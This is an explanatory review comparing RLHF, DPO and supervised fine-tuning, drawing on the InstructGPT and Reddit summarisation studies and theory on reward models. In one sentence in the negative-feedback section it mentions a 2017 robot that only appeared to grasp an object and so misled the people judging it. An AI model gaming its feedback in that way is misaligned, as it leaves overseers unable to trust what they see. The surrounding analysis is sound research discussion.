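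Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, although Stiennon and colleagues added the penalty partly to prevent that loss. Without any penalty, the optimal policy would write A every time. But a single weight, $\beta$, controls both how closely the policy follows the reference policy and how widely it spreads its answers. Slocum and colleagues split it into two weights, $\alpha$ for spread and $\beta$ for closeness, which makes the optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the two correct phrasings in the example, A and B, get 68% and 31%, and the wrong answer, C, gets 0.3%.

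A real network can stop writing B even when A and B have equal scores. With rewards of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and a very small $\beta$, the ideal policy writes A 75% of the time and B 25%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens if the network cannot reach that ideal. Suppose that it writes C 1% of the time whenever it mixes A and B in those proportions, but never when it writes only A. Mixing lowers the average reward by 0.01 but also lowers the KL divergence by about 0.35. At $\beta = 0.05$ that reduction in KL divergence is worth 0.017, so mixing is better. At $\beta = 0.02$ it is worth 0.007, so writing A every time is better.

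Nothing in these objectives rewards the model for using B as well as A. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes more generally that the reward in RLHF does not take diversity into account. A developer who wants both phrasings to appear equally often has to change the rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) does this by raising the rewards of good answers that the reference policy seldom writes. At $\beta = 0.05$, B would need a score 0.055 above A's to become as common as A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats the inherited 3 to 1 ratio as a bias in its own right, because people who like A and B equally gave the model no reason to favour A.

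### Tolerance, familiar wording and variety

People who say that RLHF lets a model phrase answers in its own way may mean any of three things:

- **Tolerance of paraphrase:** training doesn't count a good answer as a failure because of its wording.
- **Familiar wording:** training builds on phrasings the model can already produce.
- **Variety:** the finished model gives different answers when asked repeatedly.

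Training tolerates different phrasings when it scores whole answers by their quality and the scorer gives paraphrases similar marks. This doesn't require comparisons, because a developer could also score the model's answer by checking its meaning against a reference answer. SFT can achieve much the same effect on average with enough demonstrations, so scoring whole answers should help most where good answers vary widely and demonstrations are few.

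Reinforcement learning uses wording familiar to the model because it trains on on-policy answers, the ones the model samples itself. The model can only be rewarded for an answer it has written. If it samples about eight answers per prompt, as InstructGPT did, an answer with a probability of 0.1, like B, has a 43% chance of never appearing, whereas SFT trains on B however unlikely it is. *SRFT* (2025) found that, in Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, SFT changed token probabilities across the whole response, while reinforcement learning changed only a small subset of them. This fits Goldberg's point about hard phrasings, though a model may also need an answer that it would never have written unaided.

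Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that unfamiliar phrasings make SFT less effective. They multiply each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, so unfamiliar wording counts for less. Training on 100,000 mathematics problems this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT. The gain for LLaMA-3.2-3B was much smaller, 3.5 points compared with 2.1. Since the method uses only written answers and no reward model, it supports Goldberg's claim that SFT has this problem more than his claim that a reward model is the solution.

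RLHF can reduce variety while delivering the other two. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2023) found that RLHF generalised better than SFT but produced less diverse output. Favouring familiar wording can also reduce variety. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a single-token answer with B's probability of 0.1 would get a third of the weight of one with A's probability of 0.3. Klypa and Cherednichenko, who want more varied output, build on focal loss, a weighting that favours rarer answers. At a typical setting, it gives the rarer answer about 1.2 times the weight of the more common one.

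## Theory: what a reward model can add to the data it was trained on

A reward model scores new answers without any new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases the strongest theoretical objection to RLHF on this fact. Training a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, and sampling answers from the policy cannot add any, so a developer should do at least as well by fitting the language model directly to the human comparisons. In practice RLHF often does better, and most of the paper is about why.

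The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be what people prefer, $X$ the comparisons collected from them, and $Y$ anything computed from $X$, with or without random draws. Then, in the form given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026),

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The reward model is one possible $Y$, and a million new answers with its scores attached are another. If nothing in the comparisons bears on whether people like a solemn or a cheerful account of the moon landing, the million scores won't reveal it either.

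The inequality applies only if no outside information enters the process. According to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), an outside signal such as a verifier can add information, but extra randomness alone cannot. A reward model built from a larger or differently pretrained network could bring in knowledge that the policy lacks. If both start from the same network, the reward model does not have this advantage.

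The inequality also counts information that only unlimited computation could extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string. The string contains no more information than the seed and the program, but an observer with limited computing power cannot tell it from noise. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a related measure under which computation can create usable information. So the inequality does not rule out a reward model that helps by making the information in the comparisons easier to use.

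### Fitting the policy to comparisons directly

DPO is the best-known way to skip the reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which, solved for the score, gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy they are training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. Each answer to a given prompt then has an implied score,

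$$u(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

and DPO trains the policy with the reward model's pairwise loss, using $u(y_w) - u(y_l)$ as the difference between the scores. Suppose 73 out of 100 labellers prefer the moon-landing answer about pictures to the one about a rocket. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, both implied scores are zero, and the predicted preference is 50%. To predict 73%, the two implied scores must differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the first answer over the second have to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. RLHF's optimal policy makes the same shift when two scores are 1 apart.

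The size of each training step depends on a weight, which is larger the more wrong the current prediction is. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 once the policy predicts the labeller's choice with 73% confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### When both routes end at the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and fitting a policy directly to the comparisons produce the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring functions, where a policy's scoring function is defined by its log-ratios, as in DPO. Both methods then search the same set for the function that best fits the comparisons, so they find the same one.

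Call the policy that direct fitting finds $\hat\pi$. The reward model is then $\beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for this reward, which is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{\,\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})} = \hat\pi$$

Despite its additional sampling and scoring, RLHF arrives at the same policy as direct fitting. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers, so poor data leads both methods to the same poor policy.

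The proof also assumes exact optimisation (each stage finds its best solution) and, for simplicity, that there is only one such solution. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. The condition on scoring functions is less artificial than it sounds, because developers often build both models from the same network. InstructGPT is an exception, because its reward model was much smaller than its largest policy.

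### The same comparisons, with different results

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of forum posts. They used models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each model first went through SFT on about 117,000 written summaries. The roughly 93,000 human comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project.

In the offline version, DPO trained the SFT model on the stored comparisons. For the online version, the team trained a standard reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new pair. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

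Online training clearly beat offline training, although the theorem predicts a tie. GPT-4o compared the summaries on 600 prompts, and the team repeated the training with three random seeds. The online run from the SFT model took as many steps as the offline run, so extra training steps didn't explain the difference. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, even though the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as that model. The improvement remained when the researchers measured the training objective itself instead of using GPT-4o's judgments.

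Studies that compare SFT with RLHF usually change both the kind of human data and the way of training on it. This experiment changed only the training method, since both versions used the same human comparisons. It therefore supports training on the model's own answers, but it cannot show whether comparisons are better than demonstrations. The online version was also a limited form of RLHF, because the policy wrote all 25 summaries per prompt before the round began, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes.

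### Five explanations that do not account for the gap

Perhaps feedback on a model's own likely answers is more useful than feedback on somebody else's. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old answers, so it contains no new human judgement. Given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling, but sampling may still be the only practical way to find it.

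Another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline methods is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy. Its loss involves only stored answers, so it needs comparisons that cover the possible answers well. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but don't think it fully explains it. In earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap, and their own online and offline versions used the same form of regularisation.

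Online training might also make optimisation easier. Redundant data can help with this, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original numbers already determine the solution. To test this, the team also had the policy write summaries for the prompts in the SFT dataset, and the reward model ranked them. This nearly tripled the online training set but hardly changed the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's summary.

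The fourth explanation is that reward models can learn from a wider range of data than policies can. The stored comparisons included summaries from many different models. To test the explanation on a narrower dataset, the researchers took two summaries per prompt from the SFT model alone and had GPT-4o choose between them. Online training that started from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. Online training that started from the finished DPO model still improved it, which this explanation cannot account for.

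Finally, reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers, and Swamy and colleagues found that they do. They picked the best of $N$ sampled summaries using either a standard reward model or the scores implied by DPO, and the standard reward models led to better picks. But the standard models were already better at predicting held-out human comparisons similar to those in the training data. This leaves unexplained why two models with the same starting point and the same data should differ in how well they predict those comparisons.

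### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, which means that a good answer can be easier to recognise than to produce. For example, a person who couldn't write a good bear story may easily see that one is dull. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the difference between recognition and recall in human memory, and to the distinction in computer science between checking a solution and finding it.

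Swamy and colleagues use a maze to show why this affects the amount of data needed. To learn to judge a route, a model needs examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall beat other routes. To learn to walk the maze from any position, it needs to know the best direction at every junction, including junctions that appear in few examples.

A language model faces a junction at every token. Suppose a policy has written the text $s$ and is considering the token $a$. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the value it needs is

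$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

where the sum covers every answer that could follow. To choose the first word of a moon-landing explanation, the policy must in effect account for all the explanations that begin with each candidate word. A reward model only has to score the finished explanation. DPO's scores look like those of a reward model, but they consist of token probabilities, so DPO has to learn the harder function.

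This matters only if a simple function takes less data to learn than a complicated one. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that large neural networks tend to find simple functions without needing more examples. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning computes a policy from it. The search covers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct fitting searches all policies. Under a second theorem, RLHF gives the same result as direct fitting restricted to those simple-reward policies, provided the policy can represent the optimum exactly and the fitted reward stays within the simple set. The later conference abstract of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes the benefit as needing less data.

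This explanation is compatible with the data processing inequality. The reward model adds no information, and with unlimited comparisons its advantage should disappear.

### Tests that shrink the gap

If judging is easier than writing, a small reward model should be able to guide a large policy. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking summaries as reward models of the same size as the policy, and that larger ones were not noticeably better. This fits their explanation, at least for summaries.

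They then looked for tasks where online training should not help, such as writing a two-word summary. With so few tokens to plan, writing one should be about as easy as judging one. GPT-4o generated the example pairs, ranked them and judged the results. Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a stored reference summary. To judge summaries by this measure, a model must in effect have learned the reference text, and it can then write that text out itself. Online training gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

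Neither result is conclusive. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement of any kind. In the ROUGE-L test, the learned reward model did not have the reference summaries for new prompts, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Inaccurate scores would give no benefit even if judging summaries were easier than writing them.

Two other results fit the explanation less well. When the stored answers all came from the SFT model, online training from that same model lost its advantage, although judging summaries had not become any harder. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than Swamy and colleagues allow. They also trained on smaller and smaller portions of the human comparisons, and the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points. If their explanation is right, the gap should eventually close as data increases. They infer that even the full dataset is far too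 small for that. This is plausible, but if so, the experiment could hardly have counted against their explanation. They claim only that their hypothesis has the least evidence against it.

### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both models can represent the ideal solution. They assume unlimited comparisons and ask which method comes closer to the best policy under the true reward.

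| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

RLHF does better than DPO when the policy network is the main limitation, because an accurate reward lets it find the best policy the network can represent. When the reward model is the main limitation, DPO does better because it doesn't use one. If both models are limited but can represent the same functions, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well, as Swamy and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

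Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model has a further advantage when comparisons are limited. In their task, answers have two tokens and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model that looks for a rule with few features has an error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the first expression is about a third of the second, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because its policy has to learn values that mix the reward with the reference policy's token probabilities, and these values lack the reward's simple structure.

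Achieving this advantage takes more computation. Shi and colleagues guarantee only an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for a computationally efficient way of finding the few relevant features. As the number of comparisons grows, this bound falls more slowly than DPO's and eventually exceeds it.

Their experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with another model supplying the true preferences. RLHF beat DPO when the team froze half of the policy's layers, but lost to it when they restricted the reward model instead. The separate reward model also degraded less than DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000. These are small models, but the reversal is informative because the team weakened one part at a time.

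Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO cannot always fix a weak policy. Their version labels new pairs using people's true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues' version uses a learned reward model. Swamy and colleagues emphasise that online training improved the DPO model in the experiment where all the stored summaries came from the SFT model, while Shi and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that online training cannot improve DPO much.

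The results above concern policies trained on comparisons, but *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) reports a related theorem about imitation. When experts solve the same problem in different ways, a model that imitates $n$ of their solutions falls short by at least an amount proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the solutions vary. A verifier trained on scored solutions has an error that shrinks as $H/n$, where $H$ is the length of a solution. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound for imitation and quarters the bound for the verifier. This gives some support to the claim that variety makes written answers harder to learn from. However, the verifier's bound is smaller only when $n$ exceeds roughly $H^2/\sigma^2$, which can be a large number when answers are long.

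### Being told that an answer is wrong

An older argument for reinforcement learning is that it provides negative feedback. Goldberg points out that a demonstrator controls everything the learner sees, and can mislead it by leaving out important examples. If every demonstration happens to be short, the model may learn that good answers are always short, and nothing in the data contradicts this. If the model instead proposes its own answers and a teacher judges them, it will at some point give two sentences to a user who wanted an essay, and the teacher will reject them. Even a hostile teacher cannot hide the mistake if it judges truthfully.

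SFT does push some answers down, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others, but a theorem by Swamy and colleagues shows that this accomplishes little. In a simplified form of SPIN, which treats each written answer as the winner of a comparison and the model's own answer as the loser, the average update is exactly the SFT update. Penalising everything the model writes, good or bad, has no effect on average because the probabilities must still add up to one, so negative feedback is useful only if it distinguishes bad answers from good ones.

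A developer can use negative feedback without reinforcement learning, since DPO also learns from rejected answers. Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the model's own current mistakes. Goldberg's guarantee is weaker here because the feedback comes from a reward model and not the teacher. The reward model may give a high score to a bad answer unlike any that people compared. People can also give wrong feedback in good faith, as they did in 2017 when a robot only appeared to grasp an object. Goldberg thinks negative feedback is part of the reason for using reinforcement learning, but he says the premise of a negligent demonstrator may not hold in practice.

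Feedback also can't correct a mistake until the learner makes it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training is limited by what the model produces. Such training mostly reshapes existing behaviour and does little to introduce new kinds of answer.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

During SFT the model only continues stored answers, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A driving program trained to imitate a careful driver has the same problem, because once it drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a situation the driver never demonstrated.

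Suppose a model chooses a bad token 0.1% of the time while its text still resembles the training data, and that in the worst case every token after the first bad one is bad too. In a 200-token answer, a slip at the start spoils 200 tokens and a slip at the end spoils one. Adding these up gives

$$0.001 \times (200 + 199 + \dots + 1) \approx 20$$

spoiled tokens on average. For a 400-token answer the figure is about 80, so doubling the length quadruples the damage. If the model has learned to recover immediately, the averages are only 0.2 and 0.4, and the damage grows in proportion to length. The classic remedy in imitation learning, called DAgger, lets the learner act and has an expert label the right action in each situation it reaches.

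The argument applies imperfectly to text. A language model that writes one odd word often continues sensibly, so the worst case is unusual. When text does degenerate, it tends to repeat phrases, and researchers disagree about the cause. Swamy and colleagues add that a language model cannot delete a token, whereas a driver can steer back onto the road. The model can add a correction, which may help in a long explanation but would spoil a one-sentence summary.

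RLHF also provides weaker corrections than DAgger. DAgger's expert gives the right action at each step, while the reward model gives one score for the whole answer, and that score may be wrong. The proof that DAgger's errors grow only in proportion to length therefore does not carry over directly to RLHF. DAgger also needs no comparisons, since a person could correct the model's own half-finished answers by writing better continuations. So exposure bias is an argument for training on the model's own text, whatever kind of human data is used to correct it.

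Exposure bias could still explain part of Swamy and colleagues' results. It too predicts almost no benefit from online training on two-word summaries, because errors can't build up over so few words. It doesn't obviously predict the failure with ROUGE-L, where the summaries were of normal length, unless the reward model's scores were poor.

### How large the effects are

The theorems describe how errors change with data, length and model capacity, but their constants are unknown for real language models. Nobody has measured how much simpler human preferences about summaries are than the policy that satisfies them. Swamy and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to compare the two.

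Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own answers, but it had limited success as a judge, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. A 32-billion-parameter judge did better, whereas larger reward models did not in the summarisation experiments. *The Future of Facts* also cites cases where models generate better than they verify, the reverse of the gap that Swamy and colleagues rely on.

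The benefit of training on a model's own answers may also shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several of the model's answers to a prompt against one another. Both were used to train models that judge computer code, which were then tested on how well they picked the best of several candidate programs. GRPO led by 23 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. Tests can establish the right verdict on code, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for a bear story.

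## Experiments in which people compared supervised and RLHF models

The practical case for RLHF rests largely on two OpenAI studies in which people chose between the outputs of supervised and RLHF models. The 2020 study covered only summaries, while the 2022 study, which introduced InstructGPT, covered almost anything a customer might ask for. People clearly preferred the RLHF model in both studies. But these results are evidence against supervised training only if the supervised models had good data, and neither study used the best supervised data that the same labelling effort could have produced.

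### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and about two thirds of the posts were about relationships. For their supervised baselines, they fine-tuned models built like GPT-3 to reproduce these summaries.

For the RLHF models, the team hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries. Without seeing the post, a labeller first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, and then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. About 28,000 of the 64,832 comparisons were between a model's summary and the one by the post's author. The team trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the comparisons, and then used PPO to train policies of the same two sizes against the reward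 models.

In the final test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the author's. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries roughly 70% of the time.

The RLHF models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can include more information. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's figure to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

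Labellers also gave the summaries marks out of 7. The larger RLHF model got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries that posters wrote themselves. It also did better on accuracy and coherence, but its biggest advantage was in covering the important points. In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is cycling to the beach with a girl the next day for his first ever date. The supervised model's summary mentions the girl and the beach and asks what to bring. The RLHF model's summary adds that the date is tomorrow, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited.

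The result does not depend on OpenAI's private models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction with Pythia models. The gains from RLHF grew with model size, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 judged the outputs, so this is weaker evidence about what people prefer.

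### The quality of the summaries that the supervised model copied

OpenAI's labellers judged summaries using detailed instructions, which gave most weight to capturing the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy. The people who wrote the Reddit summaries had never seen these instructions. A referee for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (NeurIPS 2020) calls such reference summaries "usually noisy" in a review published with the paper.

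A model that imitated the authors perfectly would win about half the time, because people could not tell its summaries from the authors' own. The supervised model's 43% should therefore be compared with roughly 50%. A perfect imitator might do slightly better than that, because the researchers had every model pick its most probable next token, which tends to smooth out the oddities of individual writers, but it was unlikely to get far above 50%. The supervised model also got full marks for 20% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the authors' summaries, which suggests that it had nearly caught up with the text it was copying. If so, its data was limiting it more than its training method.

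Stiennon and colleagues write that a fair test would have required spending a similar amount of labeller time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuning a supervised model on them. They judged this "prohibitively expensive", since collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours, and left it to future work. The study is therefore good evidence that training on careful comparisons works better than imitating summaries written without such care, but little evidence about how it compares with imitating summaries written with the same care.

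The RLHF models also trained on more posts. Reinforcement learning needs no written summaries, so the team could use posts whose summaries it had filtered out, which raised the total to 287,790. (Both totals include about 5% held back for testing.) Being able to use such posts is an advantage of RLHF, but it is another difference between the two models.

The researchers then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The larger RLHF model, whose human data came only from Reddit, did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news sites' own summaries. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the RLHF model's summaries were rated higher than human-written ones of equal length.

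However, the human-written news summaries were a weak baseline. Labellers gave the article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human summaries. Adjusting for length reduced this gap but did not remove it. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. This is probably because the summaries were written as highlights for a news site, often for readers who had already seen the headline.

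A more useful comparison from the same experiment is between the supervised and RLHF models trained on Reddit. Neither was fine-tuned on news, and the RLHF model's news summaries were significantly better. This suggests that it had learned something about summarising that carried over to other kinds of text, although the supervised model had been trained on the weaker Reddit summaries.

### InstructGPT against its supervised baseline

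InstructGPT's supervised data was better suited to its purpose, because labellers wrote the demonstrations for the project. But the study's best-known results compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. Labellers preferred the output of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The win rate of 85% (± 3%) mentioned earlier is for InstructGPT against GPT-3 when both have 175 billion parameters. Both results combine the effect of the demonstrations with that of the later training.

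Measuring what RLHF added requires a comparison with the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used the 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the common baseline, partly because its performance fell near the middle of the range. InstructGPT beat it 73.4 ± 2% of the time, or nearly three wins for every loss. This margin is large but noticeably smaller than the margin over GPT-3.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of supervised data, FLAN and T0. Both pair existing language-processing tasks, such as classification and question answering, with plain-language instructions. The team trained each of the two models on about a million examples, roughly 80 times the number in InstructGPT's demonstration set. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time.

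| Model (175 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | About 1 million examples of public tasks | 26.8 ± 2% |
| FLAN | About 1 million examples of public tasks | 29.8 ± 2% |
| SFT | About 13,000 demonstrations | 50% by definition |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning | 73.4 ± 2% |

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why FLAN and T0 performed poorly. Researchers choose public tasks that a program can grade, and such tasks make up only a small part of what OpenAI's customers asked for. The public datasets also lack the variety of inputs that real users would supply. A model can be trained on many examples of classifying reviews and answering reading-comprehension questions and still have little training in writing stories.

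The table also supports the case for supervised learning, because by win rate, choosing better supervised data helped about as much as RLHF did. FLAN, T0 and the SFT baseline all learned by imitation from the same pretrained model, so they differed mainly in their data. The SFT baseline, trained on 13,000 suitable demonstrations instead of a million public examples, beat FLAN and T0 in 70 to 73% of comparisons. Adding rankings and reinforcement learning produced a model that beat the SFT baseline 73% of the time. The paper describes FLAN and T0 as only "slightly worse" than the SFT baseline, which seems inconsistent with losing about seven comparisons in ten.

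Together, though, the two improvements were smaller than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If preferences followed it exactly, a model that beats the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time would beat FLAN about 87% of the time and T0 about 88%, but the actual figures were 78% and 79%. Win rates are a rough measure, and one model can please people on prompts where another was already doing well.

### Differences between the two InstructGPT models

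A win rate of 73% over the SFT model would settle more if reinforcement learning were the only thing separating the models. It wasn't.

| | SFT baseline | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 16 passes through the data | 2 passes through the same data, with some pretraining text mixed in |
| Human rankings | Used only to choose the final version | Used to train the reward model |
| Prompts from customers | 1,430 with demonstrations | The same, plus 26,584 with rankings and 31,144 with no labels |
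| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 4.9 | 60 |

The prompts are probably the most important difference. The test prompts came from OpenAI customers who had not contributed to the training data. Other customers wrote 80% of the prompts used for the rankings, but only 11% of the SFT prompts. Labellers made up the rest of the SFT prompts, mainly because the project needed instructions to train on before it had customers who wrote them. The RLHF model therefore had far more practice on requests like those in the test, whatever the merits of its training method.

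The labellers' own prompts also led to shorter demonstrations, which averaged 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts. A model trained mostly on short answers may well write too little when a customer wants a story or an advertisement. A separate test on offensive language provides slight evidence of this. The SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate responses. More demonstrations on customers' prompts might have fixed this without a reward model.

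The researchers chose the final SFT baseline by its reward-model score, so the rankings helped the baseline a little too. This choice mattered because the usual measure, how well the model predicts the wording of demonstrations it has not seen, had stopped being useful. The SFT model got worse on that measure after one pass through the data, but further training on the demonstrations improved both its reward-model score and people's ratings. This is a small piece of evidence that matching somebody's exact words is a poor measure of quality.

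The pretraining text that the team mixed into reinforcement learning probably does not explain the gap, since leaving it out made little difference to labellers' preferences. The extra compute is a more plausible explanation, since the RLHF run used about twelve times as much as the SFT run. Using more compute on the same 13,000 demonstrations would probably not have helped much, though, so the extra compute matters mainly in combination with the shortage of data.

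The study also had no SFT model trained on demonstrations that labellers had spent as many hours writing as they had spent ranking. They might have written many demonstrations for the customers' prompts in that time, because reading, marking and ordering up to nine answers per prompt was slow. Such a model would still have differed from InstructGPT in data and training method, but not in the amount of human work.

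### The people who judged the results

The labellers who compared the models came from the same group that had supplied the rankings. If that group had unusual tastes, such as a preference for cautious answers, the reward model would learn them, the policy would be trained to satisfy them, and the same group would then approve of the result.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the original labellers by hiring a second group who had produced none of the training data. The new group had similar preferences and also favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 by a wide margin, so the original labellers' personal quirks are unlikely to explain the results. However, the second group came through the same hiring companies and judged answers by OpenAI's idea of a good one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT tends to hedge on simple questions partly because the instructions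 told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

The SFT baseline had some of the same advantage, since its demonstrations also came from this pool of labellers. The summarisation study is more lopsided, because its supervised models learned from Reddit users, while its RLHF models learned from OpenAI's labellers, who also judged the summaries.

InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first during training, but for the final evaluation the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared most about those. This change probably made both the supervised and RLHF models look worse, since an answer that followed a dubious instruction well could have ranked high in the training data and low in the evaluation.

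### Later comparisons with an equal budget

Recent human evaluations do not necessarily fill the gap. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blind test in which people preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning 50.7% of the time and its base policy 8.7% of the time, and the rest were ties. Four language models that judged the same comparison gave the trained model higher win rates, of 57 to 62%. The human judges were not experts, and the paper uses the test only as a check on its automatic scores. The trained model was again compared with a model that lacked the extra training, rather than with one for which the same effort had gone into written answers.

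*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) comes much closer to the experiment that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples at various sizes, from 100 to 20,000, and varied how many were written answers for SFT and how many were preference pairs for DPO. Their more than 1,000 training runs covered summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. The main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. For each task, the written answers and the preferences came from the same type of source, either people or a language model.

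With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the number of examples grew, it helped to use a larger share of them for preferences. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. InstructGPT's split was close to the more efficient of these, with 28% of its labelled prompts used for demonstrations, although each of its rankings contained many comparisons.

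In mathematics, applying DPO directly to the pretrained model brought only modest gains, while first spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT with written solutions improved results by 15 to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the answers to find out why. The pretrained model often gave an answer without any working, and DPO penalises a policy for moving far from where it started. A few written solutions taught the model to work step by step, which preference training could then build on. Even the best split of the budget between SFT and DPO beat SFT alone only modestly in mathematics.

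These results favour comparisons at an equal budget, which the OpenAI studies could not establish. They also partly separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning, because DPO trained the policy on stored answers rather than on its own attempts. Swamy and colleagues instead kept the human comparisons fixed and found a further gain from training on the model's own summaries. Together, the two studies make it plausible that both comparisons and reinforcement learning contributed to InstructGPT's 73%, but they can't show how much each contributed.

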